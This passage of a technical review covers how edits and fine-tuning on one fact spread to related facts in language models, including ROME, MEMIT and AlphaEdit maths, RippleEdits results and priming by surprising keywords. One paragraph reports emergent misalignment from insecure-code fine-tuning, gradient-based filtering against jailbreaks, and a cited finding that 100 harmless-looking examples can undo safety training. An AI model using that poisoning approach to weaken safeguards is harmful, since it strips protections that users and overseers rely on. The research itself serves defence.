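Edits also often fail to carry over to another language. Qin and colleagues edited facts in Baichuan, a model trained on Chinese and English, using one language and then tested them in the other. The model rarely gave the new answer in the other language, and most GradSim values were close to zero. This fits the rule, since a step has no first-order effect on an output whose gradient is perpendicular to it.

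The similarity between two prompts' gradients does not reliably match whether the prompts should have the same answer. A statement and its negation have similar gradients, although their answers should differ. The same fact should get the same answer in English and Chinese, but its gradients in the two languages are dissimilar. The paper's summary links all three failures to low gradient similarity, which does not fit the negation result, where similarity was high.

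### What GradSim does not show

Qin and colleagues state that their evidence is correlational. They did not change the similarity between two facts' gradients and check whether the edit's spread changed with it. Facts with similar gradients may also share subjects, wording or frequency in the training text, and any of these might affect how well an edit spreads.

GradSim also failed to predict spillover on the two RippleEdits tasks where answers should stay the same after an edit. The researchers found no significant correlation between GradSim and the change in log probability, and they take this to mean that GradSim is relevant only where knowledge should change. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with the first-order rule, which applies equally to wanted and unwanted changes. They may have found no correlation because they measured signed changes, so rises and falls could cancel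 out.

Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, instead measured the absolute size of each change. They tested GradSim on facts that the editor had not targeted, using five editing methods and 1,000 pairs of edited and unedited facts per model. They compared GradSim with their own measure, CLaRE, the cosine similarity between two facts' hidden states at one middle layer. The table shows the range, across the five editing methods, of each measure's rank correlation with the change in the original answer's log probability.

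| Model | GradSim | CLaRE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.53 to 0.56 | 0.75 to 0.82 |
| GPT-J | 0.51 to 0.60 | 0.80 to 0.85 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.31 to 0.47 | 0.70 to 0.80 |

GradSim predicted the size of these changes only moderately well, and least well in the newest model. Hidden states predicted it better and take up far less memory. In Llama 3, one fact's gradient takes up about 32 gigabytes, compared with 16 kilobytes for one hidden state.

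The result does not refute the first-order rule. The five methods rewrite a few middle layers, and CLaRE compares hidden states at the last of the layers most important for storing facts. GradSim uses the gradients of all the parameters, although only the edited ones can contribute to the spread.

The correlations may also be too high. Baser and colleagues chose pairs that cover a wide range of effects, which tends to give higher correlations than random pairs would. CLaRE's correlations with a second outcome, the overall shift in the logits, are 0.80 to 0.88 in the main Llama 3 results but only 0.62 to 0.71 in the layer-by-layer analysis, which should use the same pairs.

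*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a pattern closer to the one in Qin and colleagues' data. Huang and colleagues tested five editing methods on GPT-J with RippleEdits. On average, the edits correctly updated 63% of the facts that should have changed but broke 65% of those that should have stayed the same. A measure of how strongly two facts move together in parameter space correlated positively with propagation for most methods, but only weakly with damage. Damage was greater when the edited fact's key vector was close to those of the facts meant to stay the same, or when these facts were densely packed. Huang and colleagues also describe these patterns as correlational.

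### Choosing training data by gradient

Stronger evidence comes from experiments that select training examples by their gradients and then train models on them. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) developed a fast way to compare gradients, using only compressed gradients from a model's last four blocks. They first applied it to models that give harmful answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on insecure code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. They measured how often a random example of insecure code had gradients more similar to those of the harmful answers than a random example of secure code did. This happened 60% of the time for a Qwen model and 87% for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, compared with 50% expected by chance. The gradients therefore showed a link between the insecure code and the harmful answers, but much more clearly in the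 Mistral model.

Reddy and colleagues then computed gradients for all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, and removed the 20% whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers. Training on the remaining data reduced the success rate of an automated jailbreak attack by up to 22%, and the models largely kept their other abilities. This method worked better than using a language model to judge which examples to remove. They also cite a 2024 experiment by He and colleagues, in which fine-tuning on 100 harmless-looking examples with gradients similar to those of harmful answers raised the success rate of attacks to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples.

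These interventions show that gradient similarity can find examples whose effects spread to other prompts. They do not prove that the similarity causes the spread, because the selected examples share other features. Many of the examples that Reddy and colleagues removed contained arithmetic word problems or failed attempts to use software tools.

Changing the gradients directly is a more specific test. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of directions linked to bad behavior in general. Removing them from the hidden states during fine-tuning on insecure code prevented the behavior from spreading, but removing them from the weight gradients made almost no difference.

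## Editing one stored fact and disturbing similar ones

The first-order rule only approximates how a training step spreads from one answer to others. Some fact-editing methods instead change a layer using an explicit formula, so we can calculate exactly how much of the change in that layer reaches every other fact.

### A layer as a lookup table

Each block of a language model contains a feed-forward layer, which processes each position in the text separately. The layer turns the hidden state into a longer vector, the key *k*, and multiplies the key by a matrix *W*. The block adds the result, the value *v* = *Wk*, to the hidden state. In 2022 Meng and colleagues introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which treats *W* as a lookup table in which the key identifies a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and the value holds what the layer has stored about it.

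Suppose an editor wants the model to place the Eiffel Tower in New York instead of Paris. ROME works in four steps:

1. Choose a layer that matters for recalling facts, usually in the early or middle part of the model.
2. Put many random openings before the subject's name and average the keys at the name's last token. This gives the edited key *k*\*.
3. Search for a value *v*\* that makes the model answer "New York", with a penalty for changing how it continues "Eiffel Tower is a".
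4. Change *W* so that *k*\* retrieves *v*\*.

Many matrices would satisfy the last step, and ROME picks the one that disturbs other keys least. Let Δ be the change in *W*, and let *r* = *v*\* − *Wk*\* be the required change in the value. ROME minimizes the average of ‖Δ*k*‖² over a large sample of keys, on the condition that Δ*k*\* = *r*. This average depends on the sampled keys only through their covariance *C*, the average of *kk*ᵀ. Setting the derivative to zero gives Δ = λ*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹ for some vector λ, and the condition then determines λ. The result is the update that Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, give for ROME:

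Δ = *r* (*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ / (*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*\*)

Multiplying Δ by another key *k* shows what happens to a neighbor:

Δ*k* = *r* × (*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*) / (*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*\*)

The neighbor's value moves in the same direction as the edited one, and the fraction is its share of the change.

For example, suppose the keys have two dimensions and the stored keys vary more along the first axis, so that *C* is diagonal with entries 4 and 1. If the edited key *k*\* is (2, 1), then *C*⁻¹*k*\* is (0.5, 1), and the denominator is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2.

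| Key | Cosine similarity to the edited key | Share of the change |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), edited | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | 0.89 | 0.5 |
| (1, 2) | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| (2, −1) | 0.60 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.45 | 0.5 |

The edit changes the output for the key (1, 2) more than the output for the edited key itself, and it leaves the output for (2, −1) unchanged, even though that key has a cosine similarity of 0.60 to the edited key. Cosine similarity is only a rough guide to how much an edit affects other keys' outputs, because *C*⁻¹ gives less weight to directions that many stored keys use.

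The formula also explains why most unrelated facts survive an edit. Averaged over the sampled keys, the squared share is 1/(*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*\*), which is 0.5 here. For a typical key, the denominator is about the number of dimensions, so in a layer whose keys have 10,000 dimensions, the root mean square share would be only about 1%. Facts about the edited subject are the exception because ROME takes the key from the subject's name, which gives every fact about the Eiffel Tower nearly the same key and a share close to 1.

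MEMIT, which Meng and colleagues introduced later in 2022, extends ROME to many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. With the edited keys as the columns of a matrix *K* and the required changes as the columns of *R*, its update to a layer is

Δ = *RK*ᵀ(*C* + *KK*ᵀ)⁻¹

MEMIT balances the new facts against the old ones instead of enforcing the new ones exactly. For the single edit in the example, every share shrinks by a third, including the edited key's, so the neighbors' shares stay the same relative to the edited key's.

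### What each test of damage catches

An edit is specific if it leaves unrelated facts unchanged. Suppose researchers edit a model to place the Eiffel Tower in New York. The most common test of specificity is to ask the model the same question about a similar subject, such as where the Louvre is. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, added two tests. One is to ask about a different attribute of the Eiffel Tower, such as its color. The other is to ask about the Louvre right after a sentence that places the Eiffel Tower in New York. The model passes if it gives the true answer a higher probability than the edited object, "New York".

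They edited one fact at a time in GPT-J, using ROME, MEMIT and a related method called PMET. The table gives the percentage of questions passed.

| | Similar subject | Other attribute, same subject | Similar subject, after the edited sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 82 | 80 | 62 |
| ROME | 80 | 12 | 30 |
| MEMIT | 81 | 26 | 38 |
| PMET | 81 | 28 | 40 |

All three methods appeared to do little damage on the similar-subject test, as the small shares of other subjects suggest. But the edited models got most questions about the edited subject's other attributes wrong. After ROME edits, for example, the model tended to say that the color of the Eiffel Tower is New York. On those questions, it gave the edited object an average probability of 48%, compared with 3% for the true answer.

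The error reaches the answer through attention. The edit places a strong signal for "New York" at the subject's last token, and some attention heads then focus on that token whatever the question is. When Wang, Tang and colleagues restored the original attention weights in ten consecutive layers, the edited object's probability fell by 54% in one of their two tests and by 90% in the other. This is causal evidence that much of the error depends on the changed attention, even though the edit did not change the attention parameters.

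RippleEdits, a benchmark by Cohen and colleagues, tests whether related facts change when they should, which the tests above do not. Four of its tests measure this propagation, and two measure spillover. The table shows all six for an edit that gives Prince a fictitious sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Test | Question after the edit | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Yes |
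| Compositionality I | What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | Yes |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Yes |
| Subject aliasing | Who are Prince Roger Nelson's siblings? | Yes |
| Preservation | Is Tyka Nelson still Prince's sibling? | No |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | No |

The two compositionality tests differ in where the edited fact sits in the chain. In the first, the model goes from Prince to the new sibling and then to a fact about that sibling. In the second, it starts from another entity, the record label, and must reach Prince before it can use the edit.

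Cohen and colleagues kept only edits that had succeeded and questions that the model could answer before the edit. After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL correctly answered 27% of the logical generalization questions, 38% of each kind of compositionality question and 38% of the relation specificity questions, so the edits broke about 62% of its answers about the subject's other attributes. Every model and method got at least 87% of the subject aliasing questions right, presumably because the subject's two names lead to similar internal vectors.

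An editing method can do well on one kind of test and poorly on another. MEND, which trains a second network to turn gradients into edits, beat ROME on logical generalization with a score of 39%, but scored only 17% and 14% on the compositionality tests. Results also depend on the subject of the edited fact. In GPT-J, ROME passed 54% of the logical generalization questions about randomly chosen subjects, but only 5.5% of those about popular subjects, which have many more related facts to update.

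RippleEdits also covers only facts within two links of the edit, so it would miss a case where editing France's capital changed the model's answer for Poland's population. It omits the similar-subject test, which other benchmarks cover.

### Two edits to one subject

A matrix can return only one value for a given key. If ROME edits a basketball player's team and then the player's citizenship, the second edit makes nearly the same key retrieve a new value. The new team is kept only if the new value also encodes it. If MEMIT makes both edits at once, the key retrieves something close to the average of the two values.

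In *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested whether editing one fact about a subject disturbs an earlier edit to another fact about it. They used MEMIT to make pairs of edits in GPT-J. When the two facts shared a subject, the cosine similarity of their keys approached 1, and the first edit succeeded much less often than when the subjects differed. In a separate experiment with longer sequences of edits, the first fact scored much lower when the last edit had the same subject than when it had a different one, which shows that the later edit interfered with the earlier one.

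The standard benchmark, CounterFact, rarely reveals this problem because it averages only 1.1 facts per subject. Duan and colleagues therefore built a benchmark with 4,503 subjects and an average of 4.9 facts each. On three models with up to 7 billion parameters, ROME, MEMIT and PMET all did worse when the edits shared a subject. Three other methods were hardly affected, but they were less effective at editing in the first place.

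### Which facts cause damage, and which suffer it

It is hard to know every fact an ordinary model has stored. Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing* by training small GPT-2-style models on artificial facts about 200 entities and 50 relations. In one set of facts, the links between entities were evenly random, while in the other a few hubs had many links, as famous people and places do in real life. The models had 6, 12 or 24 layers and learned roughly 99% of the facts before the researchers edited them with ROME.

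Facts that shared only the edited relation survived at least 99% of the time, compared with only 17% to 57% for facts that shared the edited subject, depending on the model. The edit also pushed same-subject facts harder, as the formula predicts, but the difference was sometimes small. In the 24-layer model trained on hubs, the average push was 5.9 for same-subject facts and 4.7 for same-relation facts, yet only 17% of the same-subject facts survived, while nearly all of the same-relation facts did. The size of the push in one layer evidently does not determine whether the final answer changes.

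Edits to hubs did the most damage. In the models trained on hubs, the number of links a subject had correlated with the overall drop in accuracy at 0.82 to 0.94, compared with 0.26 to 0.33 in the models trained on evenly random facts. Part of this is probably because a subject with more facts has more to lose. Damage also tended to be greater when the edit moved the subject's hidden state further, although this correlation disappeared in the 24-layer model trained on hubs.

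Takahashi and colleagues then compared the same-subject facts that broke with those that survived. These facts share a key, so the key cannot explain why only some broke. In all six models, the broken facts had relations more similar to the edited one. In one case, the average similarity was 0.59 for broken facts and 0.49 for surviving ones. Broken facts also tended to have objects in more crowded regions of the final hidden-state space, but most differences were tiny, and the pattern was reversed in one of the six models.

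A third measure, called distortion, was higher for the broken facts in every model. It divides how far a fact's final hidden state moves by how far its subject's hidden state moves. Because it uses hidden states from after the edit, it partly measures the damage itself and cannot be used to predict that damage beforehand.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, argue that similarity between a model's embeddings of two facts predicts where an edit does damage better than links in a knowledge graph, a network of entities joined by facts. They edited GPT-2 XL and measured perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to the model. After 200 concentrated MEMIT edits, perplexity fell by 0.66 for facts directly linked to the edited ones in the knowledge graph and rose by 2.61 for unconnected facts. When they linked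 facts by similarity instead, it rose by 1.18 for direct neighbors and fell by 0.80 for unconnected facts. This pattern did not hold after 50 concentrated ROME edits, when perplexity rose most for facts that were unconnected in the similarity network.

Closeness can also help an edit, but only up to a point. Huang and colleagues sorted RippleEdits edits by how close the edited fact's key was to the keys of facts that should change with it. Moderately close keys went with better propagation, while very close keys could go with worse propagation when the two facts needed different new values. A linear layer makes this conflict unavoidable. If the edited matrix *W* + Δ has to retrieve the values *v*₁ and *v*₂ from the keys *k*₁ and *k*₂, then

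‖*v*₁ − *v*₂‖ ≤ ‖*W* + Δ‖ × ‖*k*₁ − *k*₂‖

where ‖*W* + Δ‖ is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. If the keys are 0.1 apart and the values need to be 5 apart, the matrix must stretch some vectors at least 50-fold, which is likely to disturb other facts. The theorem in the paper extends this limit to a whole group of facts. The measured pattern itself is again only a correlation.

### When the new answer is far from the old one

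In work first posted in 2024, Nishi and colleagues instead studied the distance between the old answer and the new one. They arranged 2,048 artificial entities in three separate random circles, each with eight relations, such as "two steps clockwise". They then trained a two-layer model on text made up of random walks along these relations.

The model recalled 94% to 99% of the facts, depending on the circle. It also inferred facts that were missing from its training data, such as a one-step anticlockwise relation from its clockwise counterpart. Its hidden states formed rings that matched the circles, which suggests it had learned the circles' structure and not just a list of facts.

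To measure how much an edit distorts a ring, the researchers recorded the distances between the hidden states of every pair of entities. Let *D* contain these distances before the edit and *D′* the distances after it. The distortion is

‖*D′* − *D*‖ / ‖*D*‖

where the bars mean squaring all the entries, adding them up and taking the square root. It is zero only if every distance stays the same. If every distance doubled, it would be 1 even though the ring had kept its shape, so a high value does not always mean that the structure is gone.

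The researchers then replaced single facts with false ones whose answers lay one to four steps from the true answer. The table gives the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for facts in a circle that the edit did not target and the method did not try to protect. AlphaEdit is a variant of MEMIT designed to protect existing facts.

| Distance from old answer to new | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | PMET |
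|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 steps | 67 | 52 | 48 | 43 |
| 3 steps | 76 | 64 | 60 | 44 |
| 4 steps | 78 | 70 | 66 | 53 |

With ROME, the edited circle was distorted about 12 times as much for two steps as for one, and about 15 times as much for four. Nishi and colleagues call this damage representation shattering. With the other methods, the distortion rose mostly between one step and two, then stayed roughly level even though accuracy mostly kept falling.

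This finding is consistent with the rule that an edit disturbs near neighbors most. The closeness of two keys determines the neighbor's share of the change *r*, while the distance between the old and new answers affects the length of *r*. In the earlier example, the key (2, 0) has a share of 0.5, so its value moves by 0.5 if *r* has length 1 and by 2 if *r* has length 4. A large enough *r* can therefore damage even facts with small shares.

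The artificial model probably exaggerates this damage because its hidden state has only 24 dimensions for 2,048 entities, so their directions must overlap heavily. The researchers looked for the same effect in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which also represents the months in a ring. They used MEMIT to make 36 edits to statements such as "January is followed eight months later by the month of", changing the answer from September to August, July or June. The further the new answer was from the true one, the more the ring distorted and the lower the model scored on a general reasoning test.

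These experiments used the same prompts and the same number of edits at each distance, so they are good evidence that distance affects the damage. They are weaker evidence that the distorted geometry causes the lost accuracy, because a larger change to the weights could cause both. Nishi and colleagues regard the causal link as well supported but not proved.

Benchmarks that insert wildly false facts may therefore overstate the damage from realistic corrections. But correcting facts that the artificial model had learned wrongly still lowered accuracy on the untargeted circles by 22 points with ROME, 7 with MEMIT, 4 with AlphaEdit and 2 with PMET.

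### Protecting chosen neighbors

AlphaEdit protects existing facts by restricting the directions in which the matrix can change. It collects the keys of facts to keep in a matrix *K*₀ and allows only updates for which

Δ*K*₀ = 0

Such updates lie in the null space of the protected keys, so in exact arithmetic the protected values don't change.

In the two-dimensional example, protecting the key (2, 0) increases the edit's effect on some other keys, because the update may use only the second coordinate. The edited key (2, 1) still gets its full change, but the share of (1, 2) rises from 1.25 to 2, and the share of (0, 1) doubles to 1. The key (2, −1), which ROME did not affect, now gets the full change in the opposite direction. Protecting a second key that points in another direction would make the edit impossible. Real layers have many more dimensions, but the number of facts worth protecting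 is also very large.

Null-space projection also cannot protect the edited subject's other facts when they have the same key. Protecting them requires Δ*k*\* to be zero, but the edit requires it to be *r*, so no edit can do both. This may explain why, in Huang and colleagues' tests on GPT-J, AlphaEdit broke 71% of the related facts that should have stayed the same, compared with 66% for both ROME and MEMIT. AlphaEdit was much better at preserving earlier edits over a long series. After 2,000 edit requests on Llama 3, its success rate on the new facts was 98%, compared with about 62% for ROME and MEMIT. The score for unrelated facts was 66% with AlphaEdit, 47% with MEMIT and 45% with ROME.

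Huang and colleagues propose joint neighborhood optimization, which plans the edit together with its neighbors. For each edit, it lists related facts that should change and facts that should stay. It then searches for new values *v*ᵢ for the edited fact and all the facts that should change, by minimizing

Σᵢ −log *P*ᵢ + α Σᵢ (1 + *d*ᵢ)‖*v*ᵢ − *Wk*ᵢ‖² + β Σᵢⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ‖*v*ᵢ − *v*ⱼ‖²

*P*ᵢ is the probability of the correct new answer, so the first sum rewards successful edits. The second penalizes large changes, especially for facts whose keys are close to a key that should stay the same, as measured by *d*ᵢ. The third keeps the values of two facts close together when their keys are close and *s*ᵢⱼ is therefore large. The weights α and β balance the three sums. If the planned values still make the right answers too unlikely, the method rejects the edit. Otherwise, it applies an AlphaEdit-style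 update.

On Llama 3, this raised the logical generalization score from 60.5% with AlphaEdit to 72.1%, and relation specificity from 55.7% to 72.4%. Removing the penalty on large changes lowered relation specificity to 56.1%, while removing the penalty on pairs lowered logical generalization to 61.2%. The penalty on large changes therefore seems mainly to limit spillover, while the penalty on pairs mainly supports propagation.

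But the success rate of the edits fell from 99.2% to 96.2%, mostly because the method refused about 4% of requests. The extra search takes time, and someone has to supply a correct list of neighbors. In an audit of 600 edits, about 90% of the lists contained no errors among the facts checked. The lists cannot cover every affected fact, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that holding out more of the facts that should change would test generalization better.

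Two other remedies target the damage more narrowly. Wang, Tang and colleagues add a penalty during ROME's search for *v*\* that stops attention heads from focusing too strongly on the edited subject. In GPT-J, this raised the pass rate on the subject's other attributes from 12% to 28%, far below the original 80%. Success on rephrasings of the edit fell from 99.6% to 96.4%. Wang, Gu and colleagues re-edit the facts that the first edit disturbed most. Repairing five facts after each edit reduced the rise in perplexity for the closest neighbors from 1.18 to 0.98 after 200 concentrated MEMIT edits. Repairing ten left overall perplexity slightly higher than repairing five did, since each repair is another edit.

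An editor can also leave the parameters alone and put the new fact in the prompt, beginning with "Imagine that". Cohen and colleagues found that this method beat ROME by an average of 29 points on RippleEdits with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. It avoids the problem of shared keys, but the fact has to be in every prompt. LLaMA also declined to answer 71% of the questions it still got wrong, compared with 45% after ROME edits.

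## How a newly learned fact leaks into unrelated answers

One edited model gives New York as the color of the Eiffel Tower, and ordinary fine-tuning can cause similar errors. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained a model on one odd text that ends by associating joy with the color vermilion. The model then also gave "vermilion" as the color of human skin, sand and polluted water, which it described as "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". The researchers call this priming, a term from psychology for how one experience influences the response to a later one.

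### One odd text at a time

The researchers used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write 1,320 short texts, each built around one of 12 keywords. The keywords are three colors, three places, three jobs and three foods, including "vermilion", "Tajikistan", "electrician" and "haggis". Each keyword has ten texts in each of 11 categories, which range from true statements through fantasy and falsehoods to scrambled words.

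Each text had its own training run. The model trained on ordinary data in batches of eight examples, and the text replaced one example in each of 20 consecutive batches when the data were instructions with answers, or 40 when they were Wikipedia articles. The models were Gemma 2B, Llama 7B, two sizes of Google's PaLM 2, and FLAN, an instruction-tuned version of PaLM 2.

To measure priming, the researchers used test prompts on the keyword's theme, such as "The color of sand typically is". For keyword *w* and test prompts *x′*:

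priming score = average over *x′* of *p*(*w* | *x′*) after training / *p*(*w* | *x′*) before training

The memorization score is the same ratio, computed on the passage that preceded the keyword in the training text. A ratio can exaggerate the effect, since a word whose probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand scores 100 but would still almost never appear. But when the researchers sampled continuations, the keywords appeared more often and frequently replaced answers the model had previously given with high certainty.

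The leak mostly stayed within a theme. Training on a color word also raised that word's probability in prompts about countries or jobs, but much less than in prompts about colors.

### Surprise before training predicts the leak

Sun and colleagues compared eight measurements of each text before training, including its length, its readability, the model's overall loss on it and the probability of the keyword in its context. The keyword's probability had the strongest average correlation with the logarithm of the priming score. The less likely the keyword was before training, the more it leaked afterward. Priming occurred below a probability of roughly 0.001, with very little above it. The pattern held in all three model families.

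Priming depends on how surprising the word is in the particular text, and not only on how rare it is in general. Rare words could get high priming scores just because their starting probabilities are small, but the pattern also appeared among the 110 texts for a single keyword, which share the same test prompts and therefore the same starting probabilities.

The keyword's probability clearly predicted priming after only three exposures to a text, even with one exposure every 20 batches. Training on two texts with different themes at once caused as much priming from each as training on that text alone. When the researchers put the text in the prompt instead of training on it, the keyword's probability predicted priming much less well.

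### The number 79

Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) had earlier found a similar leak with a number. In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter PaLM model on invented paragraphs that contradict common knowledge. According to one, mammals came to Earth 79 million years ago. After training, the model also used 79 for the running speed of mammals, the distance they traveled and their DNA content. These prompts all require a number and are all about mammals, so the example can't show which similarity caused the leak.

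The researchers also made two other versions of each paragraph with the same keywords, one that used them plausibly and one that put all the words in random order. Both caused significantly less priming. The keywords are presumably improbable in the scrambled version too, which suggests that surprise alone is not enough. Scrambling may reduce priming because the hidden state in the middle of scrambled text is unlike that in a normal question, so less of the change carries over, but the study did not test this.

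### Two ways to reduce priming

If a low keyword probability causes priming, raising that probability should reduce priming. Sun and colleagues tested this with a method they call stepping stones, in which Gemini rewrites a text to lead up to the keyword with an explanation and a closely related word. For example, one text claims that a ripe banana is vermilion. The rewritten version first calls the banana bright red-orange and then gives "vermilion" as the more accurate word, which makes the keyword much less surprising.

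The second remedy leaves the text alone and changes the update:

1. Train on the text as usual for 20 batches.
2. Subtract the old parameters from the new ones to get the change in each parameter.
3. Undo the largest 8% of the changes in each group of parameters, and keep the rest.

The table shows the median reduction in the priming score.

| Model | Stepping stones | Undoing the largest changes |
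|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 75% | 96% |
| Gemma 2B | about 50% | about 70% |
| Llama 7B | about 50% | about 50% |

The models still learned the original text with both remedies. The researchers tested stepping stones on 48 texts, the four that had caused the most priming for each keyword. Simple rewording and adding text about the claim's logical consequences both reduced priming less than stepping stones did. This is fairly good causal evidence that surprise matters, although stepping stones also change the words around the keyword.

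However, the priming score counts only the keyword. A model trained on the rewritten banana text might start calling sand red-orange, and the score wouldn't count it. Sun and colleagues suggest including synonyms and related terms in future work. Until someone does that, we don't know how much of the 75% reduction is real and how much comes from the leak moving to neighboring words.

The researchers found the second remedy, undoing the largest changes, by accident and do not know why it works. Keeping only the largest 15% of the changes had preserved both the new fact and the priming, while keeping only the next 15% had reduced the priming. Undoing the largest 4% helped only a little. In PaLM 2, undoing the largest 8% did not make the model worse at predicting Wikipedia text.

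The 2024 study suggests a limit, because the model no longer predicted any of the keywords after Sun, Miller and colleagues removed the largest 20% of the changes from training on a false fact. The difference may come from the larger share removed or from the stricter measure, since a memorization score can stay high even when the keyword is no longer the model's first choice.

### How far geometry can explain it

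All eight measurements describe only the training text, not its similarity to the test prompts, so the study can't show whether surprise predicts the leak better than similarity does. The two also have different roles in the first-order rule. Surprise affects how much the trained answer has to change, while the tangent kernel determines how much of that change reaches another prompt.

A small model makes the second part concrete. Gong, Huang and Liang (2025), in *From Parameters to Prompts*, analyze a language model with one layer and one attention head that learns a fact made up of a subject *s*, a relation *r* and an answer *a*. In the vermilion text these would be joy, "has the color" and "vermilion". The model averages the input embeddings *e*ₛ and *e*ᵣ, using attention weights αₛ and αᵣ that sum to one, and multiplies the average by a matrix *W*. After one gradient step on *W*, the product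 *We*ᵢ for another subject *i* changes by

η(*u*ₐ − *m*)[αₛ(*e*ₛ · *e*ᵢ) + αᵣ(*e*ᵣ · *e*ᵢ)]

Here *m* is again the weighted average of the unembedding vectors. If *e*ᵢ is close to *e*ₛ, subject *i* gets almost the same push toward *a* as subject *s*. The model then tends to answer questions about *i* with *a* or one of its neighbors.

The theory assumes that the embeddings stay fixed, that one gradient step is enough to learn the fact, and that the model attends almost entirely to the subject after that step. It therefore explains why a fact about joy might spread to delight, but not why it would spread to sand.

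Relaxing the assumption about attention gives a better match. Suppose the attention weights are fixed and all the embeddings have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The push on another prompt is then proportional to the dot product of its averaged embedding with that of the trained prompt. If the model attends equally to subject and relation, the dot product is 0.5 for the trained prompt and 0.25 for a prompt with a new subject but the same relation. The question about sand therefore gets half the push that the trained prompt gets. If 90% of the attention goes to the subject, it gets about 1%. A prompt with a different subject and a different relation gets none. If this model relied heavily on the words that ask for a color, the edit would leak from joy to sand but not to countries.

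The more surprising the keyword was before training, the larger the push toward it on other prompts. Suppose training raises the keyword's probability to 0.9 in the training text, and half of the rise in its logit, relative to the other tokens, carries over to a second prompt. The keyword's odds on that prompt then grow by the square root of the factor by which they grew in the training text.

| Keyword's probability before training | Growth of its odds at the second prompt |
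|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9-fold |
| 0.001 | 95-fold |
| 0.00001 | 950-fold |

A more surprising keyword leaks more in this calculation because training has to raise its logit further over the whole run. The first gradient step is nearly the same size in both cases, since it depends on the gap between the keyword's probability and 1, which is 0.999 in the second row and 0.99999 in the third.

This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed. It implies that memorization and priming should rise together during training. Sun and colleagues found that they did over the first five steps in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma, although surprise predicted priming in all three models. The calculation also gives a smooth increase in priming, with no threshold at 0.001. Undoing the largest 8% of the parameter changes removes most of the priming but leaves the memory largely intact, which should not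 happen if a fixed share of every change reached the other prompts. The researchers write that the mechanism "still eludes us".

The one-layer theory also makes a prediction that seems to contradict their result. Gong and colleagues argue that facts a model has not learned tend to involve subjects with few neighbors, so training on them should create fewer new links than training on known facts. In their experiments, Llama 3.1 8B answered 24.8% of test questions correctly after training on unknown facts and 38.5% after training on known ones. The gap almost disappeared on a general knowledge test that differed more from the training data. But this prediction concerns unknown facts, and a surprising statement can use words the model has learned well. For example, "vermilion" is improbable in a sentence about joy, yet both words are well learned and have plenty of neighbors. The theory also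 counts only the links that training adds, so it cannot describe a new answer replacing a correct old one.

### Varying the similarity

Such replacement does happen, and one experiment on it tests the role of similarity more directly. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model which country each of a set of invented places is in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". In two intermediate conditions, the researchers replaced one or two pieces of each realistic name with random ones. They then measured how much accuracy the model lost on facts it already knew, such as which country Milan is in.

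The table gives the results for 10,000 new facts. The similarities come from the last layer before fine-tuning.

| Type of name | Average cosine similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 |

With a million new facts, the model lost 38 points when the subjects had realistic names and 4 when they had random identifiers. It learned all the new facts in both conditions, so the smaller loss isn't due to learning less. When the researchers also replaced the countries with random labels, which should be far more surprising answers, the losses were almost the same, at 41 and 4 points. The similarity of the subjects therefore had a large effect on forgetting, while the surprise of the answers had very little.

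This does not contradict the vermilion experiments, because forgetting and priming are different outcomes. A keyword can become 100 times as likely and still not displace a correct answer. A model that forgets where Milan is may not favor any one new country. An experiment that varied both surprise and similarity while measuring priming would show how the two combine, but neither study did this.

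Kaplan and colleagues also reduced the forgetting. They trained the model briefly on known facts and saved a copy, then penalized the model for moving its output probabilities away from the copy's. In a test with real facts, this cut the loss of accuracy from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned the new facts almost as well as without the penalty. With the invented places, a penalty on parameter movement left the loss near 10 points. Applying the output penalty only to the copy's 76 most probable tokens at each position reduced the loss to about 3 points, while applying it to 76 random tokens did not help.

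## How removing knowledge damages what lies near it

In the experiment with invented places, the model forgot which country Milan is in as a side effect of learning something else. Unlearning makes a model forget on purpose. A developer might use it to remove a person's private details, a copyrighted book or knowledge that helps build weapons.

### The standard: a model that never saw the data

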